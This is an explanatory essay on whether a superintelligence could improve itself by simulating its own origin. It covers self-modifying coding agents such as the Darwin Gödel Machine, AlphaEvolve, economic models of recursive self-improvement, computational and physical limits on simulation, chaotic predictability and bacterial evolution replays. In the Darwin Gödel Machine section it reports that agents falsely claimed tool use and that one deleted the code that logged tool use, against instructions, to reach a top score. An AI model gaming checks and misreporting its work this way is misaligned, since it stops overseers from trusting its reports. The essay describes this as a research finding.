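The obvious approach is to run a pilot study at each possible branch point, with perhaps 20 continuations of each option, and check whether the options differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose candidates score about 100 on average, and individual runs of the same option typically differ from that average by about 10. If changing the training order raises the average to 112, that decision is worth many more runs. If moving the laboratory to another building raises the average to 101, chance could easily explain the difference, and the searcher can skip further runs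 on that decision.

A pilot study that tests one moment at a time will miss effects that depend on a combination of changes. A faster chip might matter only if the laboratory had also chosen an architecture that could use it, and neither change would look important by itself. Testing combinations soon takes a lot of computation, because a hundred possible branch points form 4,950 pairs, even before counting the different options at each.

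Besides a decision's influence, the searcher has to consider how much history it must rerun and whether it can use what it finds. In the example, varying the last decision means rerunning one segment, while varying the first means rerunning ten. The personality of a laboratory's founder might have had more effect than any technical decision but give the searcher nothing to copy into its own code. For self-improvement, a moderately influential decision about training could be a better branch point than a very influential election.

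### The Darwin Gödel Machine

No published system appears to search through simulated histories of its own creation, but some search through versions of themselves, and these show which parts of the scheme already work. The best-documented is the Darwin Gödel Machine. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes a change and tests the result.

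*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The system can change only the code around the language model, such as the agent's tools and the order of its steps. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model reads the logs of the parent's test results and suggests one improvement. The parent writes this improvement into its own code, which creates a new agent, and the new agent attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored no better than its parent.

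Picking a parent is much like picking a branch point. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

*w* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−10(*a* − 0.5)</sup>) × 1/(1 + *n*),

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, which falls to 0.1 once it has four. An agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks starts at about 0.05. The search therefore favours strong agents that it hasn't explored much, but occasionally returns to weak ones.

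After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults, up from 20 per cent at the start. On a sample from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 per cent. The researchers also ran weakened versions of the system to see which parts mattered.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
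|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the system made almost no progress, since one bad change then damages every later agent. Always building on the current best agent also did clearly worse than sometimes returning to weaker ones. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, from rounds 4 and 56, scored below their parents. A searcher that discards simulated histories because they look unpromising halfway through could likewise lose some that would have led to the best results.

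These gains have limits. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the Polyglot sample that the search had used to compare agents, but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. When Zhang and colleagues gave the best SWE-bench agent a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of tasks, against 19 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. But on Polyglot, switching models left an advantage of little more than one percentage point over the starting agent. They conclude that the improvements are general, though the Polyglot result only weakly supports that.

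A single SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. The version with a fixed modifier and the version without an archive cost about $10,000 each, so the table doesn't show which search would do best with the same budget.

In one experiment, the system clearly gamed its own measure. The language model sometimes claimed to have used a software tool when it hadn't, so the researchers ran the search again with a score for preventing this. The scoring program looked for markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it really used a tool. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the scoring program could no longer detect false claims. Another agent scored 1.67 by actually reducing the problem, so ranking by score alone would have placed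 it below the agent that cheated. The researchers had already hidden the checking code from the agents because they had found that such gaming was more common when the agents could see it.

### Successors in 2026

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change how it chose parents or how it generated suggestions for improvement. It also relied on the fact that modifying an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at modifying itself. Learning to write better poetry would not give an agent this advantage.

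*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes changes into one program that can edit all of its own code. The new system roughly matched its predecessor on Polyglot and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It added a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. When the researchers moved the improved system to a new task, grading answers to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, it was still good at producing better agents, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that proposes changes.

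This is closer to recursive self-improvement, since the system got better at improving agents and kept some of that skill in a new field. But the language models and the tests stayed fixed, as did the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by measuring a whole clade, meaning an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent with a mediocre score can be a good parent if its descendants do well. A superintelligence searching through alternative histories could value branch points in the same way, by the quality of the histories that follow from them, but it would have to simulate many of those histories before it could judge a branch point.

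### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that searches over programs in general, not over versions of itself. Language models propose programs, automatic evaluators run and score them, and the system bases its next proposals on the better ones. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, the system matched the best known solution in about 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent.

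Some of AlphaEvolve's discoveries feed back into AI development. A scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. A better way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up that part of the code for Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so this is a feedback loop, but a very weak one. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the saving made the next Gemini any better at proposing programs. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips, and that in two days it had found better rules for managing cache memory, work that had previously taken people months. All of these claims come from Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaEvolve.

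People still decide what AlphaEvolve should look for, typically by supplying the evaluator (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025), and this can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. If mathematical problems with clear answers need that much preparation, a standard for evaluating whole minds is likely to need far more.

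Work on matrix multiplication shows how well the method can perform when the answer is easy to check. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a search for a lower upper bound on the exponent ω, which describes how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve rewrote an optimisation program, and each version ran for about five hours on one graphics processor to produce a bound. Results improved when each new version started from the best solution its parent had found, which saves work in much the same way as Tallinn's shared past. The researchers then recalculated the final bound in exact fractions to make sure rounding errors hadn't produced a false record, but a searcher has no comparable way to verify a simulated century of history.

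### Training in simulated worlds

Other systems improve by practising in a simulation. This can work very well when programmers know the rules of the simulated world exactly. Programs that played against themselves reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. However, *Hyperagents* (Zhang et al.) points out that people designed these programs' learning algorithms, which never changed.

When nobody can write down the rules of an environment, an agent can learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each possible action. The agent then practises on those predictions. Danijar Hafner and colleagues' agent Dreamer learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft this way, without human demonstrations.

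A learned world model is the closest existing thing to an origin simulation, since the agent improves by acting out events that never happened. But Dreamer also keeps playing the actual game. If its model wrongly predicts that a tunnel is safe, the agent walks into lava, and the new data help correct the model. A searcher can't correct its simulations this way when they involve choices its makers never made. It would also have to simulate far more, because an agent learning Minecraft only predicts the consequences of its own actions a short time ahead, while an origin simulation has to predict the behaviour of a society over decades.

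These results support a more modest idea than origin simulation, namely that machines can already find better programs, including better versions of some of their own parts, by searching among many variants and scoring them on tasks. The ancestors in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tree are earlier programs, which the researchers can rerun exactly, and testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350. In an origin simulation, the ancestors are laboratories and societies, and the searcher has to simulate all of them to obtain one candidate. Keeping weak-looking branches may well help when searching through histories too, but no experiment has tested this.

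### How far AI now speeds up AI research

Searching over programs can make AI better without starting a self-sustaining process. Weston and Foerster (2025) make this distinction in a table of kinds of self-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They list AlphaEvolve under systems that modify code or architecture. They put recursive self-improvement in a separate row and call it a "currently theoretical vision".

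*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a self-sustaining process would require. Its model centres on algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a system of a given ability. Progress in *A* depends on *A* itself in two ways. Past discoveries can make further ones easier or harder to find. A higher *A* also produces more capable AI, *C*, which can help with the research.

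The model measures the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output that follows from a 1 per cent change in an input. If *Ȧ* is the rate at which researchers improve algorithms, progress speeds up by itself when

ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) × ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. The product is the feedback through AI capabilities. Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1 per cent gain in capabilities speeds up research by 0.8 per cent, and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 0.5 per cent. The sum is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the growth rate falls over time unless people add more researchers or computing power. If a 1 per cent gain in capabilities came to speed up research by 1.4 per cent instead, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate without those additions.

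AI could do all the research without causing Good's intelligence explosion if each discovery made the next one much harder to find, as in Benthall's argument about recalcitrance.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough calculation with real data, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the actual gain per point has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. The team stresses that both the data and the model are very uncertain. They also find that the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

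Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI speeds up research substantially but still depends on people. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI writes more than 80 per cent of the code for the company's AI systems, but adds that developers have to check that code line by line. Schlak also interviewed Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI. Yang said people still choose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the main gap is verification. An AI that can't tell whether its latest change is good may get stuck after one round.

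Jeff Clune, who worked on both the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, told Schlak that he sees about a 10 per cent chance of a self-improving AI within two years and 50 per cent within five. He thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. He has a stake in the answer because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build such a system.

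Better search might not remove the limits on this process. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could get better at optimising benchmarks for AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. They also list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, and origin simulations would draw on the same limited supply.

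## How much computation it would take

Estimates of the computing power an origin simulation would need vary enormously, depending on how much of the world the searcher has to simulate. Turchin and colleagues put simulating a single human mind at 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, and simulating every atom in the observable universe at more than 10<sup>80</sup>. The low estimates for a whole history assume that simulating brains takes most of the computation and that nearly everything else can be faked.

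### Counting brains

*Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), an early version of the simulation argument, gives two estimates of the computation needed to simulate one brain. The first scales up the computation needed to replicate a well-understood piece of nervous tissue, the part of the retina that enhances contrast, and gives about 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. The second uses the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, and how often they fire, and gives 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. The true figure could be higher if the simulation also has to include the inner workings of each synapse.

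Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10<sup>32</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> operations. This looks low, because his figures for one brain give a total of about 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>37</sup> if 100 billion people have lived for 50 years each. But he says that an error of several orders of magnitude hardly affects his argument, because he compares the total with what a computer the mass of a large planet could do. He cites a rough estimate that such a computer could perform 10<sup>42</sup> operations a second, so even 10<sup>37</sup> operations would take it a hundred-thousandth of a second.

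The laws of physics would allow far more. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd uses a result from quantum mechanics that a system with average energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For one kilogram, with *E* = *mc*<sup>2</sup>, the limit is 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, as many as half a billion of Bostrom's planetary computers could perform. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the limit, because each one runs more slowly. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever get near it. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of its particles and isn't used for computation.

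Heat may be a more practical limit. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* releases at least *k*<sub>B</sub>*T* ln 2 of energy, where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a planetary computer that erased one bit per operation would give off about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> watts, over 16,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A solid machine the size of the Earth would have to be much hotter to radiate that much heat, and erasing bits releases more heat at higher temperatures. Its surface would have to reach about 6,600 °C, hotter than the surface of the Sun, to radiate heat as fast as the machine produced it. The builders would have to spread the machine out or use reversible logic, which in principle avoids erasing bits.

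### A century with 10,000 people

A searcher interested in its own origin might need only the last century before it appeared, and only the people who shaped that outcome. Suppose there are always 10,000 of them, at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second each. A century lasts about 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so one run takes

10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>16</sup> × 3.2 × 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations,

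before adding any environment. How long this takes depends on the machine. The sugar cube below is a design by the engineer Eric Drexler that nobody has built, and its speed is roughly that of a million current AI chips.

| Computer | Operations a second | Time for one run |
|---|---|---|
| One sugar-cube computer | 10<sup>21</sup> | 10 years |
| A thousand sugar-cube computers | 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 days |
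| Planetary computer | 10<sup>42</sup> | 3 × 10<sup>−13</sup> seconds |

Current chips use about a kilowatt each, so a single run would take a gigawatt of power for ten years. The planetary computer could complete about three trillion runs every second.

But the searcher needs many runs. The tree with ten branch points and three options at each contains 59,049 histories. Running each history 100 times to separate the effect of a decision from luck brings the total to about 5.9 million runs. The planetary computer would finish them in two millionths of a second, while a million current chips would take 59 million years.

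Even the planetary computer could complete only 10<sup>20</sup> runs in a year. That is enough to run every history once in a tree with 41 branch points, or 45 if it simulates shared pasts only once. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more, so the searcher would still have to choose its branch points carefully.

### What the cheap version leaves out

The version that needs less computation uses coarse physics, adds detail only where someone looks, and leaves out most of the population. Bostrom describes the first two methods. The simulator can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. It tracks what everyone believes, so it can fill in a plausible image when someone is about to use an electron microscope. If it makes a mistake, it can edit the memories of anyone who noticed, or go back a few seconds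 and try again.

These techniques would keep the inhabitants from noticing anything odd, but a searcher also needs the history to turn out as it really would have. Suppose a simulated engineer tests a new material for computer chips. The program could invent a failed test that seems reasonable to the engineer, ending a line of research that would have succeeded. Editing people's memories would also interfere with the decisions the searcher wants to study. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations that use little computation to outnumber those that use a lot, but to have weaker control over glitches. For a searcher, the worst glitches may be the ones that nobody inside notices, because those can change the result without warning.

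Computers are harder to fake. Bostrom says a simulation may need to represent them continuously, down to individual logic elements, because people can check their results. He thinks this would take little computation, since present-day computers are so slow by the standards of an advanced civilisation. But an AI's history includes a lot of computing. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, does as much computation as the 10,000 brains in the example. The searcher could avoid simulating the chips by running the laboratory's programs directly on its own hardware, but it would still have to carry out the training in full, because it wants to learn the outcome. Simulating what the finished AI does could take far more computation, especially if the AI is as capable as the searcher.

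Leaving out most of the population requires the searcher to know in advance who will matter. It may have a good idea of who mattered in its own history, but other people will matter in the alternatives. If a simulated funding committee backs a rival laboratory, the rival's engineers become important, and the searcher may have represented them only as rough statistical models. It could simulate people in more detail once they start to influence events, but that works only if the rough models are good enough to show when this is happening. For example, a rough model of an obscure student might never produce the idea that would have made her important.

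The searcher could test its choices about whom to leave out by simulating everyone and seeing whether the results change. Simulating eight billion people for a century would take about 2.5 × 10<sup>35</sup> operations, 800,000 times as many as the smaller simulation. The planetary computer could run the full simulation four million times a second, so it would hardly need to leave anyone out. A million current chips would take eight million years to run it once, so a searcher limited to them would need to leave people out but couldn't practically check how that affected the results.

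### Vazza's argument from physics

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza rejects the idea that a simulated Earth could be cheap. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, calculates how much information a simulation would have to hold and how much energy it would take to write that information down. His starting point is the Bekenstein bound, the most information that can fit in a region of radius *R* containing energy *E*:

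*I* = 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2).

He then multiplies the number of bits by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at the temperature of empty space today, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

| What the simulation covers | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> cm | 3.5 × 10<sup>124</sup> bits | 9 × 10<sup>101</sup> joules |
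| Earth, full detail | 1.6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> cm | 9.8 × 10<sup>74</sup> bits | 3 × 10<sup>52</sup> joules |
| Earth, coarse | 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> cm | 1.7 × 10<sup>51</sup> bits | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> joules |

The first is impossible, because the visible universe contains only about 3 × 10<sup>71</sup> joules. The second would require converting about a star cluster's mass into energy, and roughly as much again for every time step.

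The coarse version is the most interesting because it would need only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza bases its resolution on neutrinos. Physicists have detected one with an energy of about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10<sup>−21</sup> cm. He argues that a simulation with less detail than this would conflict with their measurements. Because these particles can pass straight through the Earth, he applies this resolution to the whole planet, including the core.

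This simulation would be too slow. Light crosses one neutrino wavelength in 4 × 10<sup>−32</sup> seconds, so the simulation has to update every bit more than 10<sup>31</sup> times for each simulated second. Vazza assumes it runs on the fastest computer that physics seems to allow, a microscopic black hole, which performs at most about 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per bit per second. One simulated second would then take at least 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> seconds, or more than a million years. He also tries a much longer time step of 10<sup>−20</sup> seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. The simulation would still run slower than real time, and would use as much power as a quasar, one of the brightest objects in the universe.

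The result assumes, among other things, that the simulation must hold as much information as the bound allows. In the full-detail version, that is nearly 10<sup>25</sup> bits for each of the Earth's roughly 10<sup>50</sup> atoms. Vazza accepts that fewer bits might be enough. In earlier work, he found that about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits could describe how the largest structures in the universe develop. But he doubts that an error-free simulation of events at every scale could use several orders of magnitude fewer bits than the bound allows. He also grants that reversible computing could avoid some of the energy use, though not for error correction or operations that discard information.

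The main dispute is over whether the simulation must compute everything all the time. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) replies that critics who assume this "miss the point". Video games draw only what a player can see, and he expects a superintelligence to take such methods much further, inventing details as needed and repairing any inconsistencies. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza in a commentary with the same title as his paper, and a companion essay, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, argues that a simulation only has to give its inhabitants consistent experiences. On this view, the simulation has to produce a believable reading when a physicist checks a neutrino detector, but it doesn't have to compute the neutrino's path through the planet.

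Vazza concedes that simulating one person's mind poses no obvious physical problem. But he thinks simulating a world shared by many people would quickly require a detailed model of the Earth to keep their experiments consistent. The essay objects that he asserts this without showing it. Vazza (2026) stood by his result in a social media post responding to the commentary.

His calculation is strong evidence against simulating the Earth by brute force, but it doesn't rule out methods that need less computation. A searcher studying how training decisions affect AI would gain little from that much detail. It needs realistic weather but not the exact weather on a particular afternoon, because it will average over many runs. It would need more detail only where small physical events change the outcome in ways that its coarse model gets wrong.

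Vazza finds that universes with very different physical constants could run the coarse simulation, which helps the case that our own world might be simulated from outside. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) notes that outside programmers would face the computational limits of their own universe, whatever those are. But a searcher simulating its own past is bound by the same physics as that past, so it can't escape Vazza's limits this way.

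### Replaying evolution

A searcher might want to go back much further and see what other kinds of minds could have evolved. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate the computing power needed to replay the evolution of intelligence. They assume that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, each with 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. They multiply this by ten to allow for other animals, which gives 10<sup>25</sup> neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations a second with a simple model, about 1.2 million with a realistic one, and up to 10,000 times more than that with the most detailed models.

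Simulating a billion years of this in one year would require 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, though the listed inputs suggest a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. At the top of the range, the planetary computer would need a century for a single replay. These figures cover only nervous systems, not bodies or surroundings.

The replay might also fail to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every intelligent species will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. If only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life produces human-level intelligence, no computer could find another example by starting again from simple animals. A searcher could avoid this by branching from a time when humans already existed, but it would then explore a much narrower range of minds.

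### Better uses for the same computation

Shulman and Bostrom also explain why engineers shouldn't copy evolution too closely. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defences against parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that are reliably fatal. Engineers using an evolutionary search could avoid this waste. Shulman and Bostrom say this might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, and they find no good basis for choosing between these figures. They also think an artificial environment built to reward the kind of intelligence the engineers want would probably work better than an imitation of nature.

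Much the same applies to human history. People in a simulated laboratory spend most of their time sleeping, travelling and dealing with matters unrelated to AI, and the searcher has to compute all of it. If training one advanced system takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations, one run of the low-computation version uses as much computation as training about 300 systems. The searcher could instead use that computation to train 300 real systems in different orders.

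This is the opportunity cost of the simulation, meaning the value of the best alternative use of the same resources. It could be tiny for a very large searcher. Suppose that each doubling of the computation used for direct research improves the searcher's design by one unit. Moving 0.1 per cent of its computing power from research to simulation would then reduce that improvement by only about 0.0014 units. That share would be enough for three billion low-computation runs a second on the planetary computer, or one every 10,000 years on a million current chips.

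But a searcher with a planetary computer may also have mature science and little left to learn from its past. Losing even 0.0014 units could then outweigh what it would gain.

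## Can the past be reconstructed well enough?

More computing power won't help a searcher that starts from the wrong past. How accurate the simulated past must be depends on what the searcher wants from it. It might want the actual history, in which the laboratory's director sends the same email on the same Tuesday. It might settle for a typical history, with a laboratory of about the right size and invented staff who make the kinds of decisions real staff make. Or it might want to answer a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if the laboratory had reversed its training order.

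| What the searcher wants to learn | What it needs from the simulated past |
|---|---|
| How well its models predict the known past | A good estimate of one starting point, and records of what followed |
| Which of its features were accidents | Answers to counterfactual questions about its own training |
| Which designs its makers missed | Any history that produces a working design, however unlikely |
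| How minds work in general | Typical histories |
| What other superintelligences want | Typical histories, in the right proportions |

None of these requires the complete actual history, which only a searcher that cared about its past for its own sake would need. But a counterfactual question requires part of that history, because it concerns one particular laboratory with the staff and budget it had at the time.

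### Lost records

Even small facts about the recent past can be hard to recover. For decades, researchers have grown the bacterium *E. coli* in a liquid that contains far more citrate, a salt of citric acid, than the bacteria need. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tried to find out why. He concluded that Bernard Davis added citrate in the 1940s because it helped penicillin kill bacteria, and that Davis had no reason to keep the amount low. Two other scientists told Blount that the recipe came from a liquid for growing *Salmonella*. Laboratories stored that liquid at 50 times its normal strength, and it needed extra citrate to keep a magnesium salt dissolved. Blount thinks this account confuses two similar recipes. He also looked into the plumbing of the building where Davis had worked, since iron pipes might have affected the water, but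 couldn't tell how much they had mattered.

If a full description of the past takes *n* bits and the surviving evidence determines *m* of them, then 2<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> different pasts fit the evidence. If only 40 bits are missing, about a trillion pasts fit. A superintelligence could use traces that people overlook, but some traces are out of reach. For example, light that left the Earth in 1950 is now about 76 light years away, and a superintelligence can't catch up with it.

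Missing records can also make a common outcome look like a fluke. Blount describes biologist Geerat Vermeij's survey of 78 major evolutionary innovations, in which 55 arose more than once and 23 apparently arose only once. The 23 are much older on average than the other 55, and Vermeij suggested that some may have arisen repeatedly in lineages that left no trace. A searcher might likewise conclude that its design was a lucky accident if the notes of several other laboratories that nearly built it had disappeared.

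Quantum mechanics adds a different problem because, on the usual interpretation, some events are random, such as when a radioactive atom decays. If so, even someone who knew an earlier state and the laws of physics completely couldn't be sure what came next. *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis* (Neukart, Indset and colleagues, 2022) argues that the known laws of physics prevent anyone from predicting a universe's future states by simulating it. To reproduce the universe's actual history, a searcher would need to know how every random event that mattered turned out.

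### Chaos and the prediction horizon

The missing details would matter less if their effects stayed small. In a chaotic system such as the weather, they grow. Let δ be the error in the searcher's estimate of the starting state, Δ the largest error it can tolerate, and λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow. After a time *t*, the error is about δe<sup>λ*t*</sup>. Setting this equal to Δ gives the time for which a prediction stays useful:

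*t* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every 1.5 days, λ is ln 2/1.5, or about 0.46 per day. Measuring the start 1,000 times better divides δ by 1,000, which adds ln 1,000/0.46 ≈ 15 days of accurate prediction. Another factor of 1,000 adds only another 15 days. To predict a year further ahead, the searcher would have to measure the start about 10<sup>73</sup> times better.

*HealDA* (2026), a paper on AI methods for estimating the state of the atmosphere, gives a doubling time of roughly one day for forecast errors and adds a term to their growth rate for faults in the forecasting model. If such faults shorten the doubling time from 1.5 days to one, the thousandfold improvement adds only ten days.

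The formula is optimistic because it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate. In the atmosphere, errors in small features can grow quickly and then spread to larger ones. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement adds five days of predictability, the next adds 2.5, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would then never exceed ten days, however precise the measurements. Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The transition from practical to intrinsic predictability of midlatitude weather*, call such a physical ceiling intrinsic predictability and distinguish it from practical predictability, which improves with better methods. *The Ultimate Limit of Mid-latitude Day-to-Day Weather Predictability* puts the practical limit at about ten days and the intrinsic limit at around two weeks.

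The two-week limit is now in dispute. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) searched for the initial state from which GraphCast, an AI weather model, best reproduced the weather that followed. On average, this reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. The search used the later weather to find the initial state, but a searcher reconstructing its past would also have later records.

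The improvement carried over poorly to a second model. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its average error fell by at most 21 per cent. Part of the original gain probably came from starting states that compensated for GraphCast's faults. A searcher could make the same mistake by adjusting its picture of the past until a faulty model of society gave the right results. The reconstruction would match the records, but the model's faults could reappear as soon as the searcher changed a decision.

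Vonich and Hakim (2026) followed up in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* by correcting GraphCast itself as well as its starting states. Correcting only the model worked about as well as correcting only the starting states, as did many combinations of the two, so a close fit to the record didn't show where the error lay. They then accepted a change to the starting states only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This reduced the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent. A searcher could apply the same test with two independently built models of society, though it would miss any mistake the models shared.

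Nobody has measured how fast small differences grow in human history (its Lyapunov exponent), but the weather alone may make the details unpredictable. A storm that arrives an hour late changes when some couples conceive, and therefore which children they have. A simulation of a century that gets the weather wrong after a few weeks will probably contain mostly different people by the end. A superintelligence that wants to simulate the engineers who actually built it has to keep correcting the simulation against the records, as meteorologists do when they reconstruct past weather. This works only up to the branch point, where the simulation departs from actual history, because later records don't describe the simulated history.

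### Many histories instead of one

A searcher can sample many possible histories to estimate how common each outcome is, rather than try to predict a single one. Weather forecasters do something similar when they run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. Vonich and Hakim cite evidence that ensembles have some skill up to about 23 days ahead.

Evolution gives some reason to expect patterns at this level. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) reports that individual mutations are unpredictable, yet separate groups of animals, plants and yeasts have often evolved similar traits through independent mutations in the same genes. If technology develops in a similar way, most runs might produce a laboratory much like the real one, even though none contains the same people.

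However, running more histories removes only the errors that average out. Suppose the model's answers are wrong by *b* on average, and single runs vary around that wrong answer with a standard deviation of *s*. The typical error in an average over *N* independent runs is then

√(*b*<sup>2</sup> + *s*<sup>2</sup>/*N*).

If *b* is 5 points and *s* is 10, the typical error is about 11 points with one run, 5.1 with a hundred, and still about 5 with a million.

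To find and correct *b*, the searcher needs something to compare its results with. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes this point about climate models, in an argument that Neukart and colleagues summarise. Climate models can't represent the physics of small regions in full, so they use approximations, and scientists have to check these against observations to know that they work. The searcher has no such observations for choices that its makers never made.

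The closest substitute is a case in which similar histories have happened more than once. Blount describes the *Anolis* lizards of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico, which independently evolved much the same set of body types on each island. Biologists could fit a model of lizard evolution to Cuba and test it on Jamaica. A searcher could fit its model to one laboratory and test it on another that chose the opposite training order. But day geckos on islands in the Indian Ocean evolved a noticeably different set of body types under similar conditions, perhaps because of their ancestry or subtle differences between the islands. Two laboratories would also differ in much more than their training order.

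### Replaying evolution with frozen bacteria

In one experiment, biologists replayed a real evolutionary history starting from frozen samples. In 1988, Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of *E. coli* in a citrate-rich liquid. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, so the bacteria had to live on a small amount of glucose. Every 500 generations, the researchers froze samples that they could later revive. By generation 31,500, one population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

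Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for how a population of bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. The change might have needed only an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an earlier mutation might have made it possible. They revived cells from many points in the population's history, all still unable to use citrate, and let them evolve again. If the change depended only on a rare mutation, these replays should succeed equally often from every period. If it needed an earlier mutation, those started after that mutation should succeed more often.

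They ran three experiments. One repeated the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, they put large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food and left them there for 59 and 45 days. The counts below come from Blount's thesis, which reprints the paper.

| Where the replay started | Original conditions | Plates, 59 days | Plates, 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
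| Before generation 20,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| Generations 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| Generations 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |
| All replays | 4 of 72 | 5 of 340 | 8 of 2,800 |

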